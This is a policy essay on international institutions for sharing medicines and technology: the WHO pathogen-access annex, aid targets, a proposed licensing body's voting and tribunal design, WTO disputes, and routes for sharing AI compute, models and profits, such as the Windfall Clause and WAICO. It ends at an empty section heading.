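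Samples matter less once the genetic data are public. In January 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a published sequence, before it had a sample of the virus. Negotiators therefore have to decide who may use the databases and when a user owes something in return. Those rules belong in an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and countries cannot sign the Agreement until the annex is ready.

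The annex's negotiators have already missed one deadline, and in May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The African group and the European Union presented rival designs in July. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data should be kept and when the duty to share benefits begins. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms that the WHO would then negotiate with each manufacturer. Complete contracts would leave companies less room to bargain later.

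The September round ended without consensus, although delegates told Ramakrishnan that their positions were getting closer (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, governments repeated that they would finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Until they finish, no company owes the WHO any doses under the Agreement.

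### Which promises governments kept

The 1970 aid resolution asked rich countries to make their "best efforts" to give 0.7% of national income in aid by the middle of the decade. It gave poor countries no way to enforce the promise and nothing to withhold if donors broke it. Aid from the main donor countries was 0.34% of their national income in 2024, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects the figures. In 2025 it fell by 23.1% after inflation, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record. At 0.7%, it would have been about $470 billion.

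Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target in 2025. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) attributes three quarters of the fall to the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9%. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a projected further fall of 6.9% in 2026.

Governments' core contributions to the United Nations system fell by 27% in 2025, while their core support for the World Bank rose by 6.4%. This is slightly encouraging for a GIJI modelled on the Bank. However, donors have more votes than poor countries at the Bank, whereas the GIJI would give the two groups equal numbers of seats.

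The Multilateral Fund differs most clearly from the aid target in what donors got for their money. The Fund's donors needed developing countries to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, and those countries could refuse. The Pandemic Agreement rests on a similar bargain, but its terms are still unsettled, and public genetic data weaken the bargaining position of countries that supply pathogen samples. COVAX had less to offer rich governments that could buy their own vaccines.

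The modest, predictable cost probably also helped the Multilateral Fund. Its donors knew roughly what they would owe for three years and could see the technical estimate behind it. The aid target, by contrast, grows with a country's income and has no end date. But a small cost would not have been enough without a common interest. COVAX's early needs were tiny compared with what the pandemic was costing rich countries, and the money still came too late.

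The GIJI's designers offer donors faster growth in the world economy, a better reputation, and a fairer hearing for their companies than a single government might give them. Growth and reputation are weak reasons to pay, because a country would enjoy most of the extra growth whether or not it contributed, and could improve its reputation more cheaply. The fairer hearing is a stronger reason, and developing countries could offer more of it. They already have the power to license patents on their own, and could agree to use it only through the GIJI as long as donors kept the reserve full.

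The current proposal lets them keep that power without any such condition. Giving it up would be a real concession for a country like Brazil, which has used it for HIV drugs. Countries that have never dared to issue a licence would lose little by giving it up, so donors might not pay them much to do so.

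## Who would vote, judge disputes and resist pressure

An Assembly would have to vote for a licence before Brazil could use the GIJI's money and legal backing to license lenacapavir. One possible design in the IILJ text has 32 seats, with eight each for industrialised states, developing states, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and firms that hold patents. Each group would elect its own representatives. The NGOs, which might include Oxfam and Save the Children, would have to be independent of governments and companies.

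### How the votes would add up

A licence would need a supermajority of the whole Assembly and a majority in three of the four groups. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane set no figure for the supermajority, so it is assumed here to be two thirds, or 22 votes. A majority within a group is five votes.

Developing states and NGOs together have 16 votes, so they would need six more. At least five of those would have to come from the same group, because otherwise only two groups would have a majority in favour.

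| Industrialised states | Developing states | NGOs | Firms | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 22 | Passes |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 22 | Passes |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 21 | Fails by one vote |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | Passes |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 24 | Fails, because only two groups have a majority |

No group can block a licence alone, since the other three have 24 votes. This is deliberate, and the proposal gives drug companies with American support as an example of a group that should not have a veto. But four industrialised states and four firms could stop a licence that three quarters of the Assembly supports. The four states would probably be easy to find. The United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and Switzerland all have large drug companies, and several of them would expect a seat. The firms are harder to predict. A phone maker might not care about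 an HIV drug, or it might worry that its own patents would be next. If Gilead held a seat, it could vote on its own patent, because the design has no rule against it.

The paper suggests relaxing the voting requirement after a delay of perhaps a year, but doesn't specify by how much. If the Assembly dropped only the rule about groups, opponents would need 11 votes to block a licence instead of eight. If a simple majority of 17 were enough, developing states and NGOs would need one more vote. Either change would make a licence much more likely in the end, but opponents would still gain a year's delay. In the earlier example, a year at the high price was worth an extra $45 million to the firm, so it would have good reason to seek a delay even if it expected to lose the second vote.

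The result also depends on who counts as a developing country, and the proposal includes no test for this. WTO members classify themselves. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) cites a British finding that more than three quarters of them have access to the special treatment meant for developing countries. In 2019 the United States proposed withholding that treatment from several categories of members, including all those in the G20. A similar test at the GIJI would move Brazil out of the developing group. Without any test, China could count as a developing country while its companies had patents to protect.

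The head of the GIJI could propose a licence but not order one. The head would still have a good deal of power, because the Assembly could not vote on an invention that never reached it. The proposal does not specify who would appoint the head.

### Who would appoint the judges

A firm that lost the vote could challenge the decision. Expert panels would rule first, and the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Tribunal, whose rulings could serve as precedents. The firm would control its own case, including whether to accept a settlement.

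The tribunal would check only the GIJI's procedures, so it would not reconsider whether lenacapavir was spreading too slowly in Brazil. This limit protects the Assembly's judgement, but a company might be frustrated to get a careful hearing and still be unable to argue that the decision was wrong.

The tribunal would be modelled on the WTO's Appellate Body, which needs three judges for each case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, and the United States has kept the body from hearing new appeals since December 2019 by withholding its agreement. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 November 2026 at which Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused.

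American officials object that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and they list 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Howse and Langille (2023), in *Continuity and Change in the World Trade Organization*, view the body much more favourably, crediting its rulings with balancing open trade against each government's right to regulate. The GIJI's judges would eventually face the same dispute, because they are meant to build up a body of law.

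A WTO member that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration instead, but other members don't have to join them.

The GIJI's founding treaty could avoid this problem fairly easily. The Assembly could appoint judges by majority vote, or judges could stay in office until their successors were appointed. The treaty should also let a licence take effect while an appeal is pending. Rich states would then want a working tribunal, because without one their firms would have nowhere to appeal. If licences had to wait for a ruling, a state that opposed them could stop them all by blocking appointments.

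### Threats against countries that use a licence

A vote in the Assembly would achieve little if the country was afraid to act on it. Thailand had reason to be afraid after it licensed an HIV drug, because the patent holder kept newer medicines off its market. The GIJI's designers would therefore prohibit actions that people could reasonably interpret as a punishment or threat for using a licence. Their examples include:

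- withdrawing products from the country or raising their prices, unless the company treats a set of similar countries in the same way;
- threatening to cut other aid;
- threatening to withdraw support on an unrelated issue in another organisation.

The ban would begin when the GIJI started to consider a licence. A state could complain about a company or another state, and the complaint would go through conciliation, an arbitration panel and, if necessary, the Appellate Tribunal. An offender would go on a published probation list. Later complaints against it would skip conciliation and move faster, and penalties for repeat offences would rise steeply. The proposal does not specify the penalties.

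It would often be difficult to prove why a powerful state had acted, because a government with several complaints against a country can attribute its action to any of them. In the same WTO meeting, Brazil challenged two extra American duties on its products, of 25% and 12.5%. The United States said that its investigations addressed longstanding concerns about Brazilian policies. Suppose Brazil had used a GIJI licence for lenacapavir a month before the duties began. The tribunal would have to decide whether the United States imposed the duties to punish Brazil for the licence or would have imposed them anyway.

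Only states could bring complaints, so a frightened government would have to accuse the country it feared. Some developing countries have been unwilling to tell the WTO that they needed medicine, for much the same reason. Letting the GIJI's staff open a case would help, but the rules could not bind a state outside the GIJI, and a member could leave after giving notice. The protection would therefore be weakest against a powerful country that had never joined.

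### Why some poor countries defend the veto

The WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 shows why the GIJI's design avoids decision by consensus. Ministers adopted neither a work programme on WTO reform nor a package for the least developed countries, according to IEP Bocconi's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*. They also let a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions expire. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) quotes the conference chair as saying "we ran out of time". Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that the United States had wanted to make the ban permanent, while Brazil and others resisted.

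The advocacy group TWN blames American strategy and says the conference showed how a single member can prevent results. India also used its veto, stopping an agreement on investment from becoming part of the WTO's rules. Srivastava (2026), in *WTO’s MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines*, argues that this helped to defend consensus, though he also warns India against seeming to stand alone.

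Many poorer countries share India's view of the veto. South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) lists a joint paper on preserving consensus by the African Group and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states. These countries have good reason to defend the veto, because it at least lets a small state at the WTO refuse a rule that would bind it, whereas most developing countries would have no seat in an Assembly of 32.

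They would also have less to fear from the GIJI, because the Assembly could neither force a country to issue a licence nor stop it from issuing its own, though a licence the Assembly had rejected would be harder to defend. Developing countries may accept majority voting on those terms even though they oppose it for trade rules.

### Countries with too few negotiators

An equal vote gives a government less influence if it can't send anyone to the meeting. In October 2026 several smaller delegations complained that there were too many sessions on WTO reform, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The chair promised to review the timetable. Members later supported more talks in small groups, provided these remained transparent and representative (WTO, 2026).

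Legal disputes are also expensive. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), the only reported convergence in four years of reform talks is on developing countries' access to dispute settlement, with no movement reported since December 2024. Members held another information session on the subject in November 2026. They have also discussed making panel rulings final. This would help a poor country that wins its case, since a richer opponent could no longer avoid the ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body.

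Howse and Langille note that small traders often lack finance and information technology, so large companies benefit much more from the legal security that WTO rules provide. They want members to address these obstacles as well as formal procedure.

Some reforms could make the imbalance worse. At the end of 2025, more than two thirds of WTO members had not filed that year's report on their subsidies. The United States thinks some of them are deliberately hiding information, and it wants unreported measures treated worse once the member has had a chance to correct the omission. That may be a reasonable response to a large government that conceals its subsidies, but a country with three trade officials would first need help with the paperwork.

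The GIJI would have an advantage here because its staff would identify slow-spreading inventions and prepare the evidence, so a small health ministry wouldn't have to build a case against Gilead by itself. Under the proposal, this staff would be larger and more capable than the WTO's, but smaller and less independent than the World Bank's. Eight representatives of developing states could also share experts more easily than a hundred separate delegations.

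Fairer procedures at the WTO will probably have to wait. No area of negotiation had returned to substantive talks by 30 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

### American policy towards the WTO

The proposal for the GIJI treats support from the United States, Japan and the European Union as essential. American support looks very unlikely at present. The United States' *On WTO Reform* (2025) describes the WTO as one tool among several and says that it has contributed to severe trade imbalances. After the conference in Cameroon, the American trade representative wrote that the WTO "isn't a serious forum" (Greer, *Another Fish Story From the WTO*, 2026).

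The United States wants to reform the most-favoured-nation principle, which generally requires a member to give all other members the same trade treatment. Greer argues that the principle lets countries enjoy benefits without offering anything in return (IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026)). The United States also wants to make it easier for groups of members to reach agreements whose benefits go only to participants. Under one US proposal, a group could try out an agreement for perhaps five years before the whole membership decided whether to adopt it.

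The GIJI would conflict with this policy on almost every point. Its benefits would go largely to countries that paid little, and its staff would look for American patents to license. Washington already wants the WTO's staff to serve the members and not "any abstract trading 'system'". The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* reports that the WTO planned to cut its spending by about a tenth after the United States and a growing number of other members failed to pay their dues on time.

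Other countries could start without the United States, much as some WTO members have arranged their own appeals. Brazil would not need American consent to license a Brazilian patent, even one owned by an American company. A smaller GIJI could therefore still authorise licences and compensate patent holders, but it would have less money and could not punish the United States for threatening its members. It would help Brazil with the cost of a licence but offer little protection from American pressure, the kind Brazil would have most reason to fear.

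### What rich states demanded before they would share seabed technology

Governments have tried before to make technology transfer compulsory by treaty. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's control, as the common heritage of mankind. It created an international authority to manage them and a public mining company, the Enterprise, to mine some of them for everyone's benefit. If the Enterprise could not buy equally good technology on the open market, private mining contractors had to make theirs available to it on fair and reasonable commercial terms. They had a similar duty towards developing countries that mined in areas reserved for them.

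The United States voted against the convention, and President Reagan listed the compulsory transfer of private technology among his objections. Hardly any industrialised states had ratified it by 1994, when governments negotiated a second agreement to bring them in. The new agreement cancelled the transfer duty and left the Enterprise and developing countries to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they failed, the authority could ask contractors and their governments to cooperate. Most industrialised states then joined, though the United States still has not.

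Compulsory transfer may not be what had kept them out, because the 1994 agreement also removed limits on production and the duty to finance the Enterprise. But this history does suggest that a stronger GIJI, with the power to make Gilead teach a Brazilian manufacturer its methods, would struggle to attract the states whose companies have the know-how. The existing proposal is closer to the 1994 version, because it would pay companies to share their methods without forcing them to.

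Rich states also won a change in the voting rules. The seabed authority's council has 36 members, divided into groups that include the largest consumers of the minerals and the largest investors in mining. Under the 1994 agreement, a majority of any group can block most important decisions when consensus fails. The consumer and investor groups have four members each, so three states in either group can block a decision. The ozone fund's rules also require a majority of both rich and poor countries when its committee votes. The GIJI's designers copied the ozone fund's equal seats but left out this veto. Industrialised states would probably ask to restore it. Four of the eight industrialised members could then stop any licence by withholding their votes, without any firm's help.

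### Why rich states might still join

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane admit that their proposal would appeal less to powerful countries than to poor ones. They reassure the powerful countries that companies there would keep their patents in the rich markets where they earn most of their money, and then offer four reasons to join.

The most general argument for sharing technology is that faster diffusion would speed up economic growth, make a peaceful, more democratic world more likely, and let more people invent things that also benefit rich countries. The authors do not expect this to persuade many governments, so they put more weight on self-interest.

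Their most concrete reason is that companies would face less arbitrary licensing. A firm that now depends on one foreign government's decision would get notice, a hearing and a vote in which other firms took part. This would appeal to companies if they expected many national licences, but they have faced very few, and a company has little to gain from a fairer procedure that leads to more licences.

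A third reason is that companies could defend their reputations outside the press, where a slogan can persuade people more easily than a complicated explanation. If the GIJI examined a company's prices and found them reasonable, the company could cite the finding for years. This works only if the public trusts the GIJI, so it would have to rule against companies often enough to seem independent, but companies would have little reason to join if it rarely ruled in their favour.

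Governments have reputations to protect as well. According to the GIJI proposal, rich countries promised during the trade talks that created the WTO to open their markets to farm products, and damaged their reputations by breaking that promise. Joining the GIJI would be an easy way to show good faith. That argument may still appeal to some European governments, but it is unlikely to move an American administration that wants less generous terms for developing countries.

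The paper calls its plan a "hard sell" for drug companies and says public pressure in rich democracies would be essential. The four reasons seem too weak to bring about a GIJI without that pressure, though they might help a sympathetic government defend its decision to join.

### Campaigning instead of building an institution

Papaioannou thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In his view, rich and poor countries fight over material interests and power in bodies like the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, and would do the same in a GIJI modelled on them. Powerful states would support it only if it followed their own rules, and their reasons to refuse, such as lost profits and influence, are stronger than their reasons to join. Drug companies also spend millions lobbying governments to protect their profits.

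One powerful member has kept the WTO's highest court closed for seven years, which supports much of this argument. But Papaioannou takes it too far, because weak states can sometimes bargain successfully even where power is unequal, if they have something the others want. Indonesia won promises of vaccines by withholding virus samples, and developing countries won the ozone fund by staying out of a treaty that rich countries needed.

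Papaioannou's alternative is public action and campaigning, meaning organised pressure from citizens, NGOs, protest movements and alliances of developing countries. He would start locally, accept conflict and not assume that governments already share a commitment to global justice. One of his examples is participatory budgeting in Brazil, where residents help decide how to spend public money. His best evidence comes from the campaign for HIV medicines. In his account, groups such as MSF weakened the application of the world's patent rules to health and forced governments to debate access to treatment, although they did not overturn the rules themselves.

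That campaign also shows why institutions matter. Its gains included the Doha Declaration, which governments could later cite when a company objected to a licence. Campaigners must choose a few causes that the public will notice. HIV drugs attracted worldwide support, but a patented water filter or machine part probably wouldn't. The GIJI's staff could put such products on a watchlist without waiting for anyone to protest.

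Papaioannou would use campaigns to abolish patents. That is much harder than creating the GIJI and would provoke the same companies and governments. A smaller goal, such as a Brazilian licence for lenacapavir, needs neither abolition nor a new treaty. If public pressure has to come first in any case, campaigners may reasonably use it to seek that licence.

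## What could be shared when the technology is AI

Suppose the GIJI authorised a licence for every patent that a leading AI company owns, and Brazil issued it. A Brazilian software firm with that licence would still lack nearly everything it needed to build a rival to the company's chatbot, whereas a Brazilian drug maker with a licence for lenacapavir could start copying the drug.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust as they process large amounts of text, images or other data. This training takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and engineers who can fix it when it goes wrong. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) puts the compute for training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million. A patent licence supplies no data, compute or engineers, and the company that trained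 the model can keep its parameters, much of its data and most of its methods secret. TRIPS also allows compulsory licences for semiconductor technology only in narrow circumstances, so the GIJI could do little to share chip technology.

Many users never receive a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to the company's computers, which return answers. The company can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a box of pills already in a Zambian clinic stays there even if Gilead changes its mind. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written for the G7 governments by T7, a network of think tanks, describes this kind of access as "fragile and reversible".

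An institution for sharing AI would therefore need to offer more than patent licences. Dennis and colleagues examine three things that companies and governments could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. People who favour benefit sharing have different aims. Some want economic growth in poorer countries, while others want technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. A government may also want other states to cooperate on safety or with its foreign policy.

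### Sharing the means to build AI

Compute is a flexible resource to share, because a developer can use it to train, adapt or run a model. Governments could buy it jointly and let selected developers use it, much as a group of states pays for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Alternatively, a government, charity or cloud company could pay the computing bills of developers in poorer countries. Renting compute through the cloud spares those developers from buying expensive chips. The donor can increase the help as the developers' needs grow, but can also end it. Most public schemes to provide compute so far are in rich countries, including those in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

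A training programme may supply staff to American companies unless there are good jobs at home, because skilled people can leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering research grants and university partnerships alongside the courses.

Data and training methods are easy to copy, but companies guard the most valuable ones. Some of the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, equivalent to about 128 million books. A public data trust could license a collection to AI developers and take a percentage of what they earned from it. On a more modest scale, the company Cohere has released a public dataset covering dozens of languages that other developers had neglected.

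Each of these resources is much less useful without the others. A country that receives chips but has no engineers, suitable data or reliable electricity can't do much with them, and a published training method is little use to a developer who can't afford the compute. So this route requires the most from the recipient. It mainly serves self-determination, and it first benefits local developers, who might build tools for local languages, crops or diseases that foreign companies have little reason to work on.

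Helping a country make its own chips would go further, but Dennis and colleagues think this may be viable only in regions that already have advanced manufacturing. Assembling chips or running data centres is a more realistic start.

### Sharing access to finished systems

Far more people could use a finished AI system than could build one. Companies could provide access by lowering their prices, and governments could subsidise it.

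In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. The annual total of $240 was at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. Businesses that build products on a model usually pay by the amount of text it processes. Moderate monthly use of one leading model cost about $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. These prices were already falling quickly.

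A company could charge less in poorer countries, as Gilead's licensees do for lenacapavir. It would again be hard to stop buyers in richer countries from getting the lower price, because a customer in Germany can use software that makes a computer appear to be in Ethiopia. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, no leading developer was varying its prices by country, and some were reportedly losing money even at full price.

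Governments of countries with large AI companies have a commercial reason to help, since subsidies can win customers for those companies. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, for example, lends to foreign buyers of American products. Between January 2020 and September 2023 it authorised nearly $8 million for AI, which is less than the GIJI might pay for six months of one drug licence in the earlier example.

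An international body could also buy access in bulk. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. It would pool money from its member states and development programmes, work with the leading laboratories, and set its own prices. It would also pay for education and infrastructure. The Collaborative would be closer to COVAX than to the WTO, and would probably face the same problem as COVAX, because richer buyers can order first.

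People need a suitable device, electricity and an internet connection to use even a free AI service. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study of the region found that 47% of urban residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents.

This route does more for growth than for self-determination. A hospital or tax office can start using a foreign model quickly, but it may come to depend on a company that its government has no influence over.

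### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model avoids part of that dependence. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run the model, adapt it and build products with it. In effect, the developer grants a voluntary licence that is not limited to certain countries, and supplies the finished product too. But the developer usually keeps the training data and many of its methods private, so users could not easily make the next model themselves.

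By January 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open AI models hundreds of millions of times. India's government made them a core part of its plan for home-grown AI applications. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

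A model of that size is free to download but expensive to run. Even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. A university in Lusaka would need its own small cluster of specialised machines, or would have to rent them from a cloud company that could withdraw the service. Smaller open models run on much cheaper equipment but can do less.

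The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. But it can decline to publish its next model, and users would then gradually fall behind.

### Sharing the profits

If AI companies become extremely profitable, poorer countries could benefit from the money even if they use little AI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that each company promise in advance to give away part of any very large profits. The amount would depend on how those profits compare with gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Profits would be divided into brackets, as with income tax, and each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket.

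Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. All the sums are in 2010 dollars.

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
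| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would owe nearly three times what the main donor countries gave in aid in 2025, and would keep about 90% of its profit. A very successful company with smaller profits would owe little. If the world economy produced $120 trillion and a company earned $200 billion, the first $120 billion would be exempt and it would owe 1% of the remaining $80 billion, or $800 million.

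A promise like this is cheap to make early. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year. They put the expected cost in present value at about $650 million, though their stated discount rate of 10% a year gives a figure nearer $1 billion. Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year.

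The same arithmetic suggests that companies will become less willing to sign as AI improves. If the chance rose to 20% and the profits were only ten years away, the expected cost would be roughly $400 billion. American courts generally judge a company's gift by what its directors could expect when they promised it, so an early promise would also be easier to defend than a late one if shareholders challenged it.

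OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns; anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit organisation. By January 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment. According to Dennis and colleagues, no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

Critics of the Windfall Clause ask why governments shouldn't simply tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they point out that a government would probably spend the revenue at home, while the clause could send money abroad. They also worry that companies would evade the clause through loopholes or accounting tricks. An international body could help by auditing the companies and distributing the money, though it would need powers over companies that the WTO doesn't have.

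Governments could tax AI profits and use the money to raise their aid budgets, but their record on the 0.7% aid target makes this doubtful. They could also create a global fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid the dividends to poorer countries. The fund would grow if AI companies did, and donors would not have to renew their promise every year.

Cash requires the least from recipients. People need a way to receive payments, and if the money goes through a government, it has to be honest enough to pass the money on. Cash supports growth and lets people decide what they need, which may be a road or a school. It does less for self-determination, because money can't buy a model that its owner refuses to sell. But cash could become much more important. Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on distributing AI's gains, argues that if AI becomes able to do nearly every economic task,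 the main challenge for poorer countries will be access to AI and redistribution of the wealth it creates.

### The Oxford, UN and Chinese proposals

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published in December by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines several of these routes. Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", which rules out handing out dangerous models. It also sets out what poorer countries need to have in place beforehand. The framework is a research paper, so it has no budget and is not binding.

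The United Nations has wider membership but little power over AI. In 2024, its AI Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI and a network for building skills. In the Global Digital Compact that September, governments asked the Secretary-General only for voluntary ways to fund such work. The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states invited, and drew on the panel's first report (Brookings (2026)). The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras points out that none of this can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI (Magliveras (2026)).

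*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. One model it gives for these funds is the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. It also uses TRIPS as a model for technology transfer, a discouraging choice given how little poor countries have obtained under Article 66.2.

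China has gone furthest in creating an institution. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July. The 37 signatories listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Zambia, but not the United States or any member of the European Union.

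WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council has to seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If all 37 signatories ratified the treaty, 25 members would make a quorum and 17 of those could carry a decision. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could start work with only three members.

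Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. WAICO may also earn money from projects and, if the Council approves, accept gifts from companies, individuals and other governments. The treaty sets no total. At the opening conference, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If 100 countries shared these equally, each would get ten places a year.

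| Proposal | Legal form | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Contract that a company signs voluntarily | Share of future windfall profits | Proposal from 2019 |
| Oxford framework | Research paper | None | Published December 2025 |
| UN fund and skills network | Recommendations without treaty obligations | Voluntary contributions | Recommended in 2024; the related Global Dialogue first met in July 2026 |
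| WAICO | Treaty organisation | Members' dues, gifts and project income | 37 states had signed by 31 July 2026; needs three ratifications to take effect |

WAICO's formal structure most resembles the WTO's. States join by treaty, sit in a common council and try to decide by consensus. But the WTO matters because its members owe one another specific duties and can bring a case when a member breaks them. WAICO's listed functions are to match suppliers with customers, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source projects. It has no tribunal, and nothing in those functions obliges a member or a company to share a model. Magliveras thinks it might produce binding rules later. SESEC, which informs European organisations about Chinese standards, leaves open whether members would adopt standards led by China.

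### Whether AI would spread anyway

Benefit sharing may prove unnecessary. Mobile phones reached most of the world without a treaty, and software spreads more easily than phones do. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, the main chatbots were available in most countries, the price of using a model was falling, and free models were nearly as good as the best paid ones. The GIJI's staff might struggle to show that a product with hundreds of millions of users was spreading too slowly.

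This objection is strongest for chatbots and small open models. It is weaker for reliable electricity and rural internet connections, which companies have been slow to provide where customers are poor. It hardly applies to profits, because competition may lower prices but companies don't share their earnings with outsiders by default. A country could also have excellent access to AI and still lose income if machines took over the work its people now sell cheaply abroad.

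Even where sharing is needed, it may be intractable. Companies would have to give up revenue, and governments would have to spend money on foreigners or cooperate with rivals. Several of these companies and governments may have to act at once, because chips are of little use without connections or engineers.

They would also have to agree on who gets what. Suppose the Windfall Clause had just produced its $488 billion. An equal split among the UN's 193 members would give about $2.5 billion each to India and to Dominica, a Caribbean island with roughly 70,000 people. If the money were instead divided equally among the world's 8 billion people, each would get $61, so India would receive nearly $90 billion and Dominica about $4 million. A third option is to send everything to the poorest countries. A GIJI assembly with equal seats for rich and poor states could at least vote on the question,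 which neither a company nor researchers could settle with much legitimacy.

Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with things that don't need a grand agreement, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for health, farming or schools. Trials can show which of those tools work.

### Wide access and safety

An extra copy of a powerful AI model may help somebody attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon, whereas an extra dose of lenacapavir protects the person who takes it and threatens nobody else. The victims of an AI-assisted attack could be in any country, and poor countries might suffer most because they have less money to respond.

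Sharing could also increase the danger by bringing more developers into the race to build the most advanced systems. Companies that fear losing customers to a less careful rival may cut short their safety tests. Some theoretical models suggest that sharing technology can make this worse, since a country that was too far behind to compete may decide it now has a chance. Sharing money might have the opposite effect, because a country that expects a share of the profits has less reason to race.

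Some of these routes leave the provider with much more control than others. A company that answers requests on its own computers can block dangerous ones, watch for misuse and suspend a customer. A cloud provider can check whether somebody is using donated compute to train a risky model. These controls are lost once people have the files of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the files if it discovers a problem. Narrow tools, such as one that reads chest X-rays, are usually safer to share than a general model that can also write computer viruses.

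A company might also keep its strongest model to itself, either because it thinks the model is too dangerous to release or because exclusive use gives it an advantage over competitors. Dennis and colleagues warn that the desire to keep this advantage could limit what leading companies are willing to share.

If the strongest models stay inside the laboratories, cheaper subscriptions won't give poor countries access to them, and people in rich countries won't have access either. The company that owns such a model could still use it to design products or speed up research. In that case, sharing the proceeds would matter more than sharing access. Patent licences might also become useful again. If a company used a secret model to design a new drug and then patented the drug, the GIJI could license the drug without needing access to the model.

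A withheld model would also be hard for the GIJI's staff to assess. They would have to judge whether the company was protecting the public or its own advantage, and it could easily be doing both. They would also have to weigh the gains from wider access against the possible harm, and the company would hold much of the evidence about that harm.

### Access that somebody can switch off

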